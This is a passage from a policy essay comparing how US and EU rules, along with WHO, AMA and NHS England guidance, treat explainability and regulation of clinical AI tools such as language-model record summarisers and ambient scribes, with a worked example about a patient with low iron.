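Professional rules tend to be more favorable to explanation than laws are. Luciano Floridi, whom Blackman and Veerapen call the figurehead of the camp opposed to London, proposed explainability as a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The World Health Organization (WHO) made "transparency, explainability and intelligibility" one of six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI for health. It also acknowledged that full explainability may reduce accuracy and called for rigorous testing in the settings where a system will be used, so London's supporters can also cite the guidance.

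In 2024 WHO added guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data. The guidance discusses clerical and administrative tasks as a separate field of use and lists their risks, including errors and answers that vary with the wording of a prompt.

The American Medical Association (AMA) took the firmest position in June 2025. In its policy, the AMA calls for clinical AI tools whose explanations doctors can access, interpret and act on. It wants an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, to judge whether a tool is explainable, rather than the developer. It also holds that explainability does not replace evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. Independent review is the most useful part of the policy because it addresses the gap in the FDA's fourth criterion. But it would help only if the reviewer tested explanations for faithfulness, and no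 current method does that reliably for a language model's free-text reasoning. Applied strictly, the policy would rule out most of the tools AMA members already use.

In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it, and says the second kind is likely to qualify as a medical device. It asks hospitals and practices to carry out clinical safety and data protection assessments and to have the clinician review the output. It doesn't require an explanation of why the software chose a sentence. Treating the summary as the risky step is sensible because scribes often omit things, and it departs from the usual view that all documentation is administrative.

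### One tool under both systems

Suppose a family doctor's software contains a language model that reads the record of a 62-year-old man who complains of tiredness. It writes a summary, notes that his haemoglobin and iron are low, and suggests testing his stool for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Small changes to this tool can determine whether it is regulated, and the changes that matter differ between the United States and Europe.

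| Version of the tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the record and stops there | Probably not a device if the doctor can trace each statement | Depends on the stated purpose; possibly not a device |
| Adds a ranked list of tests, with the guideline and his matching results | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Normally a device that needs outside assessment, so high-risk |
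| Gives the same list without its basis | Device | No change |
| Also analyses his CT scan | Device, whatever it explains | No change |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Device, because the decision is urgent | High-risk under Annex III as well, so Article 86 applies |
| Summarises records for a public body that decides who is eligible for care | Generally not a device | High-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it |

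In the United States, the second version becomes a medical device if the vendor hides the guideline and the matching results. In Europe, the tool changes class earlier, when it starts to suggest tests, and a better explanation doesn't reverse that. Vendors therefore have less reason to show their sources under the European rules than under the American ones, but in Europe an outside body examines the product even when the explanation is persuasive.

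In the second version, the doctor's review can also fail to catch missing information. Suppose the man's record shows that he gave blood four times last year, which could explain his low iron, and the summary leaves this out. The guideline is real and the results match it, so the doctor can review everything on the screen without finding anything wrong. The FDA says recommendations shouldn't rest on inputs that omit material information, but if the vendor considers the tool exempt, nobody at the agency will have measured how often its summaries omit such information.

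### Purpose or risk

Drawing the line by purpose has practical advantages. A vendor knows the software's intended purpose before any patient is affected, and a regulator can compare that purpose with the advertising. Risk is harder to establish in advance. Hospitals rarely know, for example, how many of an AI scribe's errors their doctors catch. If vendors could avoid regulation by using their own risk estimates, small hospitals would have no way to check those estimates.

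But a rule based on software's stated purpose can miss serious harm. The Cures Act's exclusion for administrative software covers appointment schedules and billing, but also "population health management", "determination of health benefit eligibility" and the use of past claims to predict future use of care. The score that led to sicker Black patients being passed over fits that description well, even though it determined who got a nurse.

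State law has a similar gap. California's AB 3030 requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Scheduling and billing messages need no notice, even if a message postpones an appointment for a patient with chest pain until the next month.

Supporters of a line drawn by purpose can answer that these are faults in particular lists, which legislators can amend. The AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III if they pose enough risk. In the US, the health secretary can order that exempt decision-support software be treated as a device if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That power doesn't cover the administrative exclusion, so the secretary couldn't have used it on the cost-based score.

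Even the AI Act, officially described as risk-based, relies mainly on a list of purposes and then adjusts it for risk. That mixture is probably the best available, provided the adjustment can both exempt harmless uses and add harmful ones. Article 6(3) exempts harmless tasks from the high-risk class. American regulators have no equivalent way to add harmful administrative software to the software they regulate, even when an audit like Obermeyer's has measured the harm.
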